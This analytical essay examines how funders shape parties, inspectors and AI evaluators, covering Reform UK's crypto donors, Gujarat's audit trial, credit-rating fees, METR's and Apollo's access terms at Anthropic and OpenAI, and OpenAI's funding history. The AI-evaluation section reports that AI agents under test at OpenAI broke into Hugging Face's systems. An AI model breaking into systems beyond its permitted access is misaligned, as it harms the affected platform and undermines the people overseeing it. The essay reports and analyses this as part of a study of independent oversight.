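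What the party does in government also affects the family's businesses. Il Post writes that Marina and Pier Silvio spoke up whenever the prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, considered a measure that might hurt their companies, such as a tax on banks. The family has a stake in the bank Mediolanum. In the commentary *Forza Italia, la resa dei conti*, Tucci (2026) attributes Tajani's resistance to a bank tax in August 2026 to Marina. But Forza Italia has campaigned against taxes since 1994 and might well have opposed this one anyway.

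The family's name could explain most of this without the money. The party's election symbol still reads "Berlusconi presidente", and politicians who owe their careers to the father have reason to listen to his children whether or not the party owes them anything. Népszava concludes that background influence describes the family's position better than direct control, which fits what has happened so far. But the name and the money are hard to separate. Il Post reports that many of the party's other donors give to win favour with the Berlusconis. If so, part of the remaining 90% of income also depends on the family.

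### Reform UK: owning a party and paying for it

In Britain, Nigel Farage once had the kind of legal control over his party that the Berlusconi heirs lack. Reform UK began in 2018 as a limited company called the Brexit Party, and Farage came to own most of its shares, so neither the members nor the donors could remove him. In February 2025 he and his deputy, Richard Tice, gave up their shares. Ownership passed to Reform 2025 Ltd, a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders. Farage and the party's chairman at the time, Zia Yusuf, ran it. The party's new constitution lets ordinary members force a vote on the leader only if half of them request one in writing, so Farage kept most of his protection against removal.

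Christopher Harborne has paid for much of Reform UK without having any formal control over it. Harborne is a British and Thai citizen who owns a large part of Tether, which issues a widely used cryptocurrency. He has funded the party since it was called the Brexit Party, and gave it a single gift of £9 million in 2025, according to Antena 3's *Partidul Reform UK al lui Farage a primit două donații record*. In September 2026 Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, announced a gift of £36 million. LBC's *Reform UK receives second £36m donation in two days* quotes Harborne as saying that his "competitive spirit" led him to match it, and that he had already been giving about £1 million a month.

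Harborne and Delo gave 99.5% of Reform UK's declared donations from July to September, according to *Reform UK received nearly 89% of all declared private political donations* (2026), an analysis of Electoral Commission figures by Reform Watch, a site that monitors the party. Without their money, the party's declared donations would have been about £370,000 instead of £72.37 million. The figures leave out membership fees and many small gifts, but even if those had brought in another £10 million that quarter, the two men would have supplied 87% of the total.

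Such a large gift may weaken the donor's influence once the party has the money. The £72 million is more than twice the £34 million that a party may currently spend in the year before a general election, so Reform could fall out with both men and still pay for its next campaign. But Tice told LBC that the money would pay for campaign managers in almost every constituency, as well as researchers and policy staff. If Reform hires on this scale, it will need more money to pay these staff when the gift runs out.

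Reform has promised to cut taxes on crypto assets and set up a Bitcoin reserve, and it accepts donations in cryptocurrency, according to Axadle's *Reform says crypto billionaires want “nothing” in exchange for £72m donation*. Both of its patrons made money in crypto, so the party can't use one's support to resist pressure from the other on this subject. The donors say they asked for nothing. The party has ruled out giving them honours or government contracts, but that promise doesn't cover tax or financial regulation, which matter more to their businesses.

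Agreement between the party and its donors could explain the policies just as well. Farage has long supported the cryptocurrency industry, and people who hold crypto assets have reason to fund a party that already supports it. The party announced these policies before the £36 million gifts but after years of Harborne's donations, so the timing does little to show whether the money influenced them. The donors may also have been backing a likely winner, since Reform had led the polls for more than a year from April 2025.

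The party's accounts may not show the whole relationship either. In early 2024 Harborne gave Farage £5 million personally, shortly before Farage announced he would stand for parliament. The Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards is investigating. Farage calls the money a private gift and denies breaking any rule. A politician with a personal patron could depend on that patron even if his party had thousands of donors.

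### Britain's bill on donations

British law sets no upper limit on what a resident may give to a party. The Representation of the People Bill would leave that unchanged but limit gifts from British citizens living abroad to £100,000, according to Reporter.gr's *Βρετανία*. Under a clause printed in Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026), a party could not keep any gift of cryptoassets, because the gift would be treated as coming from a forbidden donor. The House of Commons passed the bill by 411 votes to 102 on 2 September 2026. A group of Labour MPs had proposed a limit of £100,000 a year for every donor, but the Commons never debated it because the government promised a taskforce on "mega-donors" instead. In late November the bill was in the House of Lords, where the government had just tabled another 180 amendments, according to Kambo's *Loose ends* (2026).

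Another proposal would restrict gifts from people who have recently returned from abroad, including gifts that parties have already accepted. Delo moved back from Hong Kong in 2026. Harborne had been living in Thailand. *Hampshire voter, Bangkok address* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Harborne changed his electoral status some months before his gift, although his own records conflict about where he lives. Reform accepted both gifts on 4 July, two days before the government announced the proposal. The party may have to return them and has signalled that it would fight this in court, according to The Straits Times' *Reform UK party’s record donations at risk under British election funds review*.

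In *Is anybody gonna find out?*, Kieran (2026) quotes the Reform MP Danny Kruger, who called the bill "a flagrantly partisan attempt to kneecap Reform UK". The other parties stand to gain from it, since together they raised about an eighth of what Reform did that summer. That doesn't make a donation limit a bad idea. By Transparency International UK's count, the share of declared private donations that came from people giving £1 million or more rose from 1% in 2015 to 74% in 2026. But parties write the rules on party money, and any rule that matters will hurt some more than others.

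### The cartel party

The usual alternative to rich donors is public money, which Lithuania's parties turned to when they gave up corporate donations. The political scientists Richard Katz and Peter Mair argued in *Changing Models of Party Organization and Party Democracy* (1995) that this makes parties dependent on the state instead. Parties were losing members while campaigns grew more expensive, and those in parliament could solve the problem by voting themselves subsidies. Because subsidies usually follow past election results, established parties get most of the money. A party that loses an election keeps much of its income and staff, so it has less to fear from defeat and parties compete less fiercely. Rival parties come to share an interest in keeping the subsidies.

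Katz and Mair called a party that depends on state funding a "cartel party". They expected such parties to develop most easily where parties already cooperated and the state was generous, as in Germany, Austria and the Nordic countries. A cartel party's leaders no longer need members' fees or unpaid work, so they have less reason to listen to members. The party grows distant from society and becomes almost a branch of the state. The state is an unusual patron in this account because the parties that receive its money also decide how much it pays.

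Ruud Koole, a Dutch political scientist, replied in *Cadre, Catch-all or Cartel?* (1996) that a cartel is a relationship between parties, so the term can't describe how any one of them is organised. He also doubted that established parties had managed to shut out competitors, because new parties kept winning seats. Later research mostly supports him on the second point. In *Party Subsidies and the Freezing of Party Competition* (2006), Susan Scarrow found little sign that subsidies had protected established parties from newcomers.

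The evidence that subsidies were the main reason parties lost touch with their members is also weak. In *Going, going, . . . gone?* (2012), Ingrid van Biezen, Mair himself and Thomas Poguntke collected membership figures from across Europe. British parties, which receive little public money, lost about two thirds of their members between 1980 and 2008. German parties, which receive a great deal, lost just over a quarter, although unification had brought them new members in the east. If subsidies were the main cause, we would expect the German parties to have lost more. Television and the general decline of mass organisations are better explanations, and parties may have sought subsidies because their members were already leaving. However, membership totals don't show how much say the remaining members have, and that part of the thesis is harder to test.

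### Poland: withholding a subsidy

Poland's established parties fought over public money, although Katz and Mair had expected such parties to protect one another's. The conservative party Law and Justice (PiS) lost power after the 2023 election to a coalition led by Donald Tusk. State subsidies were usually the main income of Poland's large parties, and PiS was due about 26 million zloty a year.

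On 29 August 2024 Poland's National Electoral Commission rejected PiS's report on its 2023 campaign. Polish law requires a party to pay for its campaign from its own election fund, and the commission found that state bodies had in effect paid for about 3.6 million zloty of PiS's campaigning, including a Justice Ministry video and army picnics that promoted candidates. It cut the party's annual subsidy and the refund of its campaign costs by three times that sum, 10.8 million zloty each. In November it also rejected the party's accounts for 2023, which put the party at risk of losing its whole subsidy for three years.

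PiS called this an attack on the opposition. Parliament chooses seven of the commission's nine members, and Tusk's coalition had nominated most of those seven. PiS had introduced that system when it was in power. Harsh penalties were not new either. The liberal party Nowoczesna had lost much of its subsidy after sending money through the wrong account in the 2015 campaign. So the cut can be explained as ordinary enforcement of a severe law, although PiS's opponents had nominated many of the people enforcing it.

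The appeal made the dispute harder to settle. In December 2024 a chamber of the Supreme Court overturned the August decision. PiS had created that chamber in its judicial reforms, and the European Court of Human Rights had ruled in 2021 that it was not a lawfully established court. The commission accepted the campaign report because of the chamber's ruling, but declined to say whether the chamber was a court. Tusk responded that, as he read the commission's decision, there was and would be no money. His finance minister, who had to make the payment, withheld the disputed sum, so the government was now deciding whether its main rival would be paid.

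PiS responded by asking supporters for donations and its members of parliament for monthly payments. Losing the subsidy pushed the party back towards its supporters, as one would expect from Katz and Mair's argument. The loss didn't make PiS more accommodating to the government, and the candidate it backed won the presidency in June 2025.

Subsidy rules can leave officials with less discretion than they had in Poland. Germany ties part of its subsidy to the fees and small donations a party collects, and never pays a party more than it raises for itself. These rules also give leaders a reason to keep their members. Italy lets each taxpayer assign 0.2% of their income tax to a party of their choice. A minister can't easily cut off either source of money, but the Italian one is small. It brought Forza Italia €788,656 in 2025, less than half the interest that the Berlusconi heirs appear to have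 waived.

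## Inspectors paid by the firms they inspect, from factory audits to AI evaluation

In many industries, the inspected firm chooses and pays the inspector, so an inspector who reports unfavourable results may lose a customer. The effect of dependence on an organisation's standards is easier to study in inspection than in party finance. A party that drops a policy its donor disliked can say that it changed its mind, but someone else can check an inspector's report by measuring a factory's emissions again and comparing them with the legal limit.

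### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for highly polluting factories in 1996. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, which had to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for filing false reports. The rules also barred teams from auditing more than 15 plants a year and firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row.

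The safeguards did not make the reports reliable. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the samples they reported. The regulator believed the reports were too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

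In 2009 and 2010 the researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system in a sample of 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 plants at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

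Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the limit for airborne particles. They had placed 73% between 75% and 100% of the limit, where an invented reading would pass a plant without attracting attention. The re-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit.

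Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than re-checks found it. The new system cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported fewer compliant readings at plants under the new one. So the improvement didn't come only from the more honest firms joining the trial.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants in the new system than at plants under the old one. The fall was clearest in water pollution and came mainly from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so those plants faced the worst consequences from an honest report. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A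 few extremely high readings at plants under the old system account for part of it, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, though the researchers had reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

The trial didn't test whether stopping firms from paying their own auditors would have worked by itself. The researchers introduced the changes as a package because the sample was too small to test each one separately. They also argue that the parts depended on one another. If plants could still choose their auditor, they would look for a lenient one no matter who paid. Without re-checks, an auditor could accept the higher fee and still take a bribe, and if the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling, auditors couldn't do the work.

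Other evidence from the trial suggests that checking had an effect of its own. Reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, although this estimate relies on assumptions about how pollution would otherwise have changed. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors under the old system became more accurate after a re-check at one of their plants.

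The old system corrupted auditors even though probably few of them depended on a single client. A team with 15 clients paying similar fees would have earned about 7% of its income from each, and could have survived losing one. But the clients all wanted a clean report, so an auditor with a reputation for strictness risked losing the other 14 as well. A low share of income from any one funder can therefore be misleading, because an organisation with many funders has little freedom if they all want the same thing.

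### Who pays for a credit rating

Evidence from credit ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Agencies once charged the investors who used the ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used the gap between these dates by comparing the ratings that both agencies gave to the same corporate bonds.

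While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A general improvement in bond quality can't explain this, because Moody's was rating the same bonds. The research covered bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. In a 2011 summary of it, Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category, enough to lower a bond's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and save the issuer about $51,000 a year.

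S&P raised its ratings only where it had more reason to please the issuer, on bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or that had lower credit quality. If it had adopted a more generous method in 1974, ratings on other bonds would probably have risen too. But the study covers one change at one agency, and it doesn't show which ratings were right, since S&P might have been too strict when investors were paying.

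Charging investors creates a different conflict, because an investor who owns a bond wants it rated highly. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which a client's position biased participants' ratings, though less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop for high ratings but denies that ending issuer payment would be enough to make ratings accurate. The Gujarat researchers similarly hold that independent funding needs other reforms alongside it.

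### Who pays AI evaluators

AI developers test their own models, and some also invite outside evaluators. As NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains, an evaluator may test what a model can do in areas such as hacking or biology, or look for behaviour its developer didn't intend. Other evaluators assess a company's safety procedures. A developer may respond to the results by adding restrictions or delaying a release.

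METR, one of the best-known evaluators, is an American nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI systems. Donations provide most of its funding. It states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. This policy used to be looser. In an earlier fundraising post, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that it was open to gifts from such employees as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR still uses large amounts of free computing from the companies, in the form of tokens, the units in which developers charge for using a model. It discloses these payments in kind.

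An evaluator can also come to depend on a donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants from the foundation Coefficient Giving of $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch AI researches AI progress and builds tests for AI models, and it would struggle to replace that money quickly. The funder isn't the company whose model is being tested, so the conflict of interest is less direct than it was in Gujarat.

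Governments can also pay for AI evaluation. Britain committed about £100 million to its AI Safety Institute, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024). The first such institutes had no regulatory powers, and some analysts worried that their closeness to industry might affect their impartiality.

Anthropic's first "embedded evaluator", a team that works inside the company, has a more familiar conflict of interest. Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and will pay for the work. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business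 with the companies they assess. The evaluation fee may matter little to a firm as large as Accenture, but a critical report could put its other business with Anthropic at risk.

### Who controls access and publication

An evaluator that takes no fee still depends on the developer for access. It may need to test a model before release, read records of its training or question the people who built it. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* recalls that when the group that became METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4, it warned that it could not reliably judge the model's dangerous abilities without testing the final version and doing its own additional training. Only the developer can grant access to an unreleased model, so *r* in the formula for the cost of keeping a rule is close to zero.

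Limited access to information affected a major evaluation in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the two groups had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the records, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set only on the last visit. The company also redacted non-public information from the report.

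METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings. But they also said that, when drafting and redacting the report, they had considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents. This is close to anticipatory compliance, even though neither group was working for a fee. It may have been the right decision, since a harsher report could have deprived the public of later ones. Still, readers can't compare the published report with the one METR and Redwood would have written if they hadn't considered that risk.

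In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The voluntary accord commits the companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but Reuters notes that it does not explain how the reviews should work.

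The companies had also promised evaluators freedom to publish. Amodei said evaluators should be able to release key findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but did not seek approval of whole reports.

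Protecting trade secrets is legitimate, but someone with experience of these dealings told Reuters that the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of a risk. As a safeguard, the companies discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This could increase an evaluator's dependence on that developer by leaving it with a single source of access.

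### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done since

By mid-October, Anthropic had given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic gave up any right to block METR's publications. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR can tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified.

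METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Evaluators in Anthropic's middle tier receive less information but can publish without permission. Those in the bottom tier, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argued that METR's six-person team cannot audit a leading AI company and will spend most of its time keeping up with the company's documents. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that banks get whole teams of them.

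OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, and presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall well short of Altman's promise. They cover short pilot projects, limit which employees the evaluators can talk to and don't include access to the company's internal messages. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

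The terms let the evaluators publish some findings but not others. Apollo, which will have six people at OpenAI for four months, can publish unfavourable findings. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal. Transluce, whose first project lasts six weeks, cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

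Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it looks more like a contractor than an inspector. According to a report that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that might sell itself to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer, although refusing such a sum is also evidence of independence.

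### After an unwelcome finding

METR has criticised Anthropic in public without losing its access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report's section on AI systems automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected in particular to Anthropic's use of a staff survey, because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator, which is treatment that a Gujarat auditor who had embarrassed a client was unlikely to receive.

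The review had limits. Much of Anthropic's evidence was not public, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. The criticism concerned the quality of an argument, and a developer might react differently if an evaluator told the public that a profitable model was too dangerous to release.

OpenAI's treatment of METR is harder to interpret. It signed a new agreement with METR after the critical Hugging Face investigation. METR had asked to examine incidents inside the company and to survey misaligned behaviour more broadly, but the first phase covers only misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of a particular kind. OpenAI might have narrowed the work because of the earlier report, or because a smaller first project is easier to manage.

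Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its sensitive-information policies. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, the dismissals could have left evaluators less informed without changing their formal access.

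The companies depend on evaluators too, which may explain why METR has kept its access. After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI needed outsiders whom the public would trust, and few organisations could fill that role. The companies had also made public promises, so excluding a well-known evaluator would embarrass them. A lesser-known evaluator has weaker protection, particularly if it still needs permission to publish.

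METR refuses company money, which removes one of the conflicts the Gujarat trial addressed. But the developer still chooses its evaluator and agrees to the scope of the work, whereas the Gujarat researchers assigned auditors at random. Re-checking results as in Gujarat would require a second outside team with enough access to repeat the first team's tests. Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator that could close a plant or cut off its electricity, which gave plants a reason to clean up once auditors reported honestly. The White House accord has no equivalent penalty, so even an accurate evaluation might change little.

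### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a system with stronger enforcement, in which a government would decide what outcomes it wanted, such as a low rate of accidents in self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which could set detailed requirements, monitor compliance and penalise violations. Competition between regulators would encourage them to develop better methods. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which such a system could regulate, though the two first published the idea in 2019, before Anthropic existed.

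A private regulator that sells its services to the companies it regulates has a reason to be lenient. Hadfield and Clark would have governments audit these regulators against the required outcomes and set rules to preserve competition and integrity. They say the model won't work, or be appropriate, in every circumstance. Gujarat's old system resembled the market they propose in that the state certified the auditors, plants had to hire one, and auditors competed for business. The auditors competed by offering cheap reports that showed compliance, and the state's power to remove their certificates didn't stop them. The system lacked the regular checks of auditors' results that Hadfield and Clark's proposal includes.

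Hadfield and Clark argue for private regulators partly on the grounds that governments lack technical expertise. But a government that can't write technical rules for AI may also find it hard to tell whether a private regulator has done its job. Hadfield and Clark could reply that judging an outcome is easier than designing a rule, which is probably true for car accidents. For the most serious AI risks, though, the outcome might be a disaster that hasn't happened yet, and current tests are a poor substitute for observed outcomes. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to get test results that reveal much about how a model behaves outside the test.

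In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used game theory to study how a government should pay private regulators. In their model, a regulator chooses whether to invest in good testing, which costs it 1 unit per company, or do no real testing, at no cost. AI companies observe this choice and then decide whether to develop their systems safely. The interesting case is when companies behave safely only if the regulator has invested.

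A flat payment gives the regulator no reason to invest in detection, since it receives the same money either way. Paying a bounty for each unsafe company it catches also fails, because companies behave safely once the regulator has invested, so it catches nobody and loses 1 unit. Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", which pay regulators unless the government discovers that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

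A simplified calculation shows how much this depends on the government. Suppose it pays *g* per company and discovers a fraction *d* of the failures. A regulator that invests earns *g* − 1. One that doesn't invest oversees an unsafe company and keeps its payment only if the government misses the failure, so it expects to earn (1 − *d*) × *g*. Investing pays better when

*d* × *g* > 1

If the government discovers every failure, any payment above 1 is enough. If it discovers one in ten, the payment must exceed 10. If it discovers none, no payment will work. The model also matches each company with a regulator, so it leaves out what happens when companies can look for the most lenient one.

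## OpenAI and its funders, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory funded by donations. By the end of 2026 it was a public benefit corporation preparing to sell shares on the stock market. It repeatedly needed more money than its existing funders would provide, and most new funders received something in return, such as a board seat, an exclusive licence or a promise to reorganise the company. These exchanges are unusually well documented because Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued OpenAI in 2024, and the case made many emails, private notes and contract terms public. Much of the early history comes from FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out facts the two sides largely agreed on.

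### Donors and the promise to stay a nonprofit

Musk founded OpenAI with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Its founding documents stated that its technology would benefit the public, that it would seek to open source the technology (publish it for anyone to use) "when applicable", and that it did not exist for anyone's private gain. The founders announced pledges of $1 billion, but donors gave far less. Musk gave about $38 million, mostly in payments of $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017. The rest covered office rent. OpenAI said in 2024 that other donors had given more than $90 million, so Musk's share over the whole period was at most 30%. His share was probably higher at the start, when he was also co-chair.

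In 2017 the founders began to doubt that donations could pay for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that does most economically valuable work better than people. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever leaned towards adding a for-profit company. Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, with Tesla as OpenAI's "cash cow". On 20 September he told the others either to leave or to continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they committed themselves. Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman gave a similar assurance.

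Here a funder openly threatened OpenAI to defend one of its own rules. The threat seems to have changed what the other founders told Musk more than what they wanted. In November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they converted it three months later "then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk, and that "it would be nice to be making the billions". At least one founder was thinking about private gain well before Microsoft invested.

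Musk's position was less principled than his email suggests. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that the judge, in an early ruling refusing to block OpenAI's restructuring, said there was evidence that Musk had himself considered making OpenAI a for-profit company. He resigned from the board in February 2018 but kept paying OpenAI's rent until September 2020.

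In March 2017 another donor, the foundation Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation said it expected to achieve more through the partnership than through the money itself, because it hoped to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It was the first outside funder known to have exchanged money for a seat on OpenAI's board, and it wanted the company to be more careful. But the seat also gave a single foundation influence that other people worried about AI did not have.

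In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter that is still one of the clearest standards for judging its later conduct. In it, OpenAI said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It expected to need a great deal of money, and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. It also promised that if a careful, like-minded project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

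### Microsoft and the capped profit

A few weeks after Musk left the board, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a new commercial venture. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Microsoft had given OpenAI discounted computing since 2016 but had not yet invested, so the turn towards commerce did not begin with an investor's demand.

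In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money. In total, investors and employees could receive more than $250 billion before the nonprofit received the remainder. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and only a minority of directors could own a stake in it. But OpenAI moved all its employees and almost all its intellectual property from the nonprofit to the subsidiary.

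Microsoft then invested three times in four years, each time with a limit on its profits.

| Date | Investment | Limit on Microsoft's profits | Limit as a multiple of the investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025 | 6, then rising |

The multiple fell after the first deal, as one would expect once the investment looked less risky. But the third limit, the largest, was much looser than it appears because it rose by 20% a year. After six increases, in January 2030, the $60 billion would have become about $179 billion. OpenAI could still say that it capped its investors' profits despite these increases.

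The agreements also gave Microsoft commercial rights. In 2019 Microsoft promised to build a supercomputer for OpenAI and became its only cloud supplier. It received an exclusive licence to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year. During that year, the contract prevented OpenAI from open sourcing the model, something OpenAI had said it would seek to do.

OpenAI might have kept the model closed anyway. Sutskever had told Musk in early 2016 that it would be fine to stop sharing the science as AI grew more powerful, and Musk had agreed. OpenAI predicted in its charter that safety concerns would reduce publication, and in February 2019 it held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model because it feared misuse. The licence therefore required OpenAI to do what it already tended to do, and gave it a commercial reason for secrecy as well as a safety one.

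In September 2020, after Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, Musk wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft". Notes of a Microsoft meeting the following month contain the phrase "we are effectively owning", and the judge wrote that this presumably referred to OpenAI. OpenAI relied on Microsoft for all of its cloud computing and could not have moved its training elsewhere quickly. However, Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, and it came to need OpenAI too as it built more of its products on OpenAI's models.

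In February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out, Altman told Microsoft about another plan to restructure OpenAI. One aim was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control". The idea seems to have come from OpenAI's management, although they were discussing it with their largest investor.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman, November 2023

By November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and the policy researcher Helen Toner. A majority could dismiss the chief executive without the consent of Microsoft or any other investor. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner used this power to dismiss Altman. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day. Mira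 Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

On Saturday investors pressed the board to bring Altman back. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt, which meant many employees could lose a large payment.

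Altman returned to the office on Sunday for talks, which failed. That night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, to replace Murati as interim chief executive. Around midnight Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. By the end of Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them all of jobs. Sutskever also signed the letter and apologised for his part in the dismissal.

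Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. The new members were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary. Microsoft soon received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

Microsoft never had a vote on OpenAI's board, but it didn't need one because it could offer to hire OpenAI's staff. After the transfers of 2019, that workforce was most of what the board controlled. Nadella's offer strengthened the threat by 700 people to resign, because they could all move to one employer that already had computers and licences to OpenAI's technology instead of finding new jobs separately.

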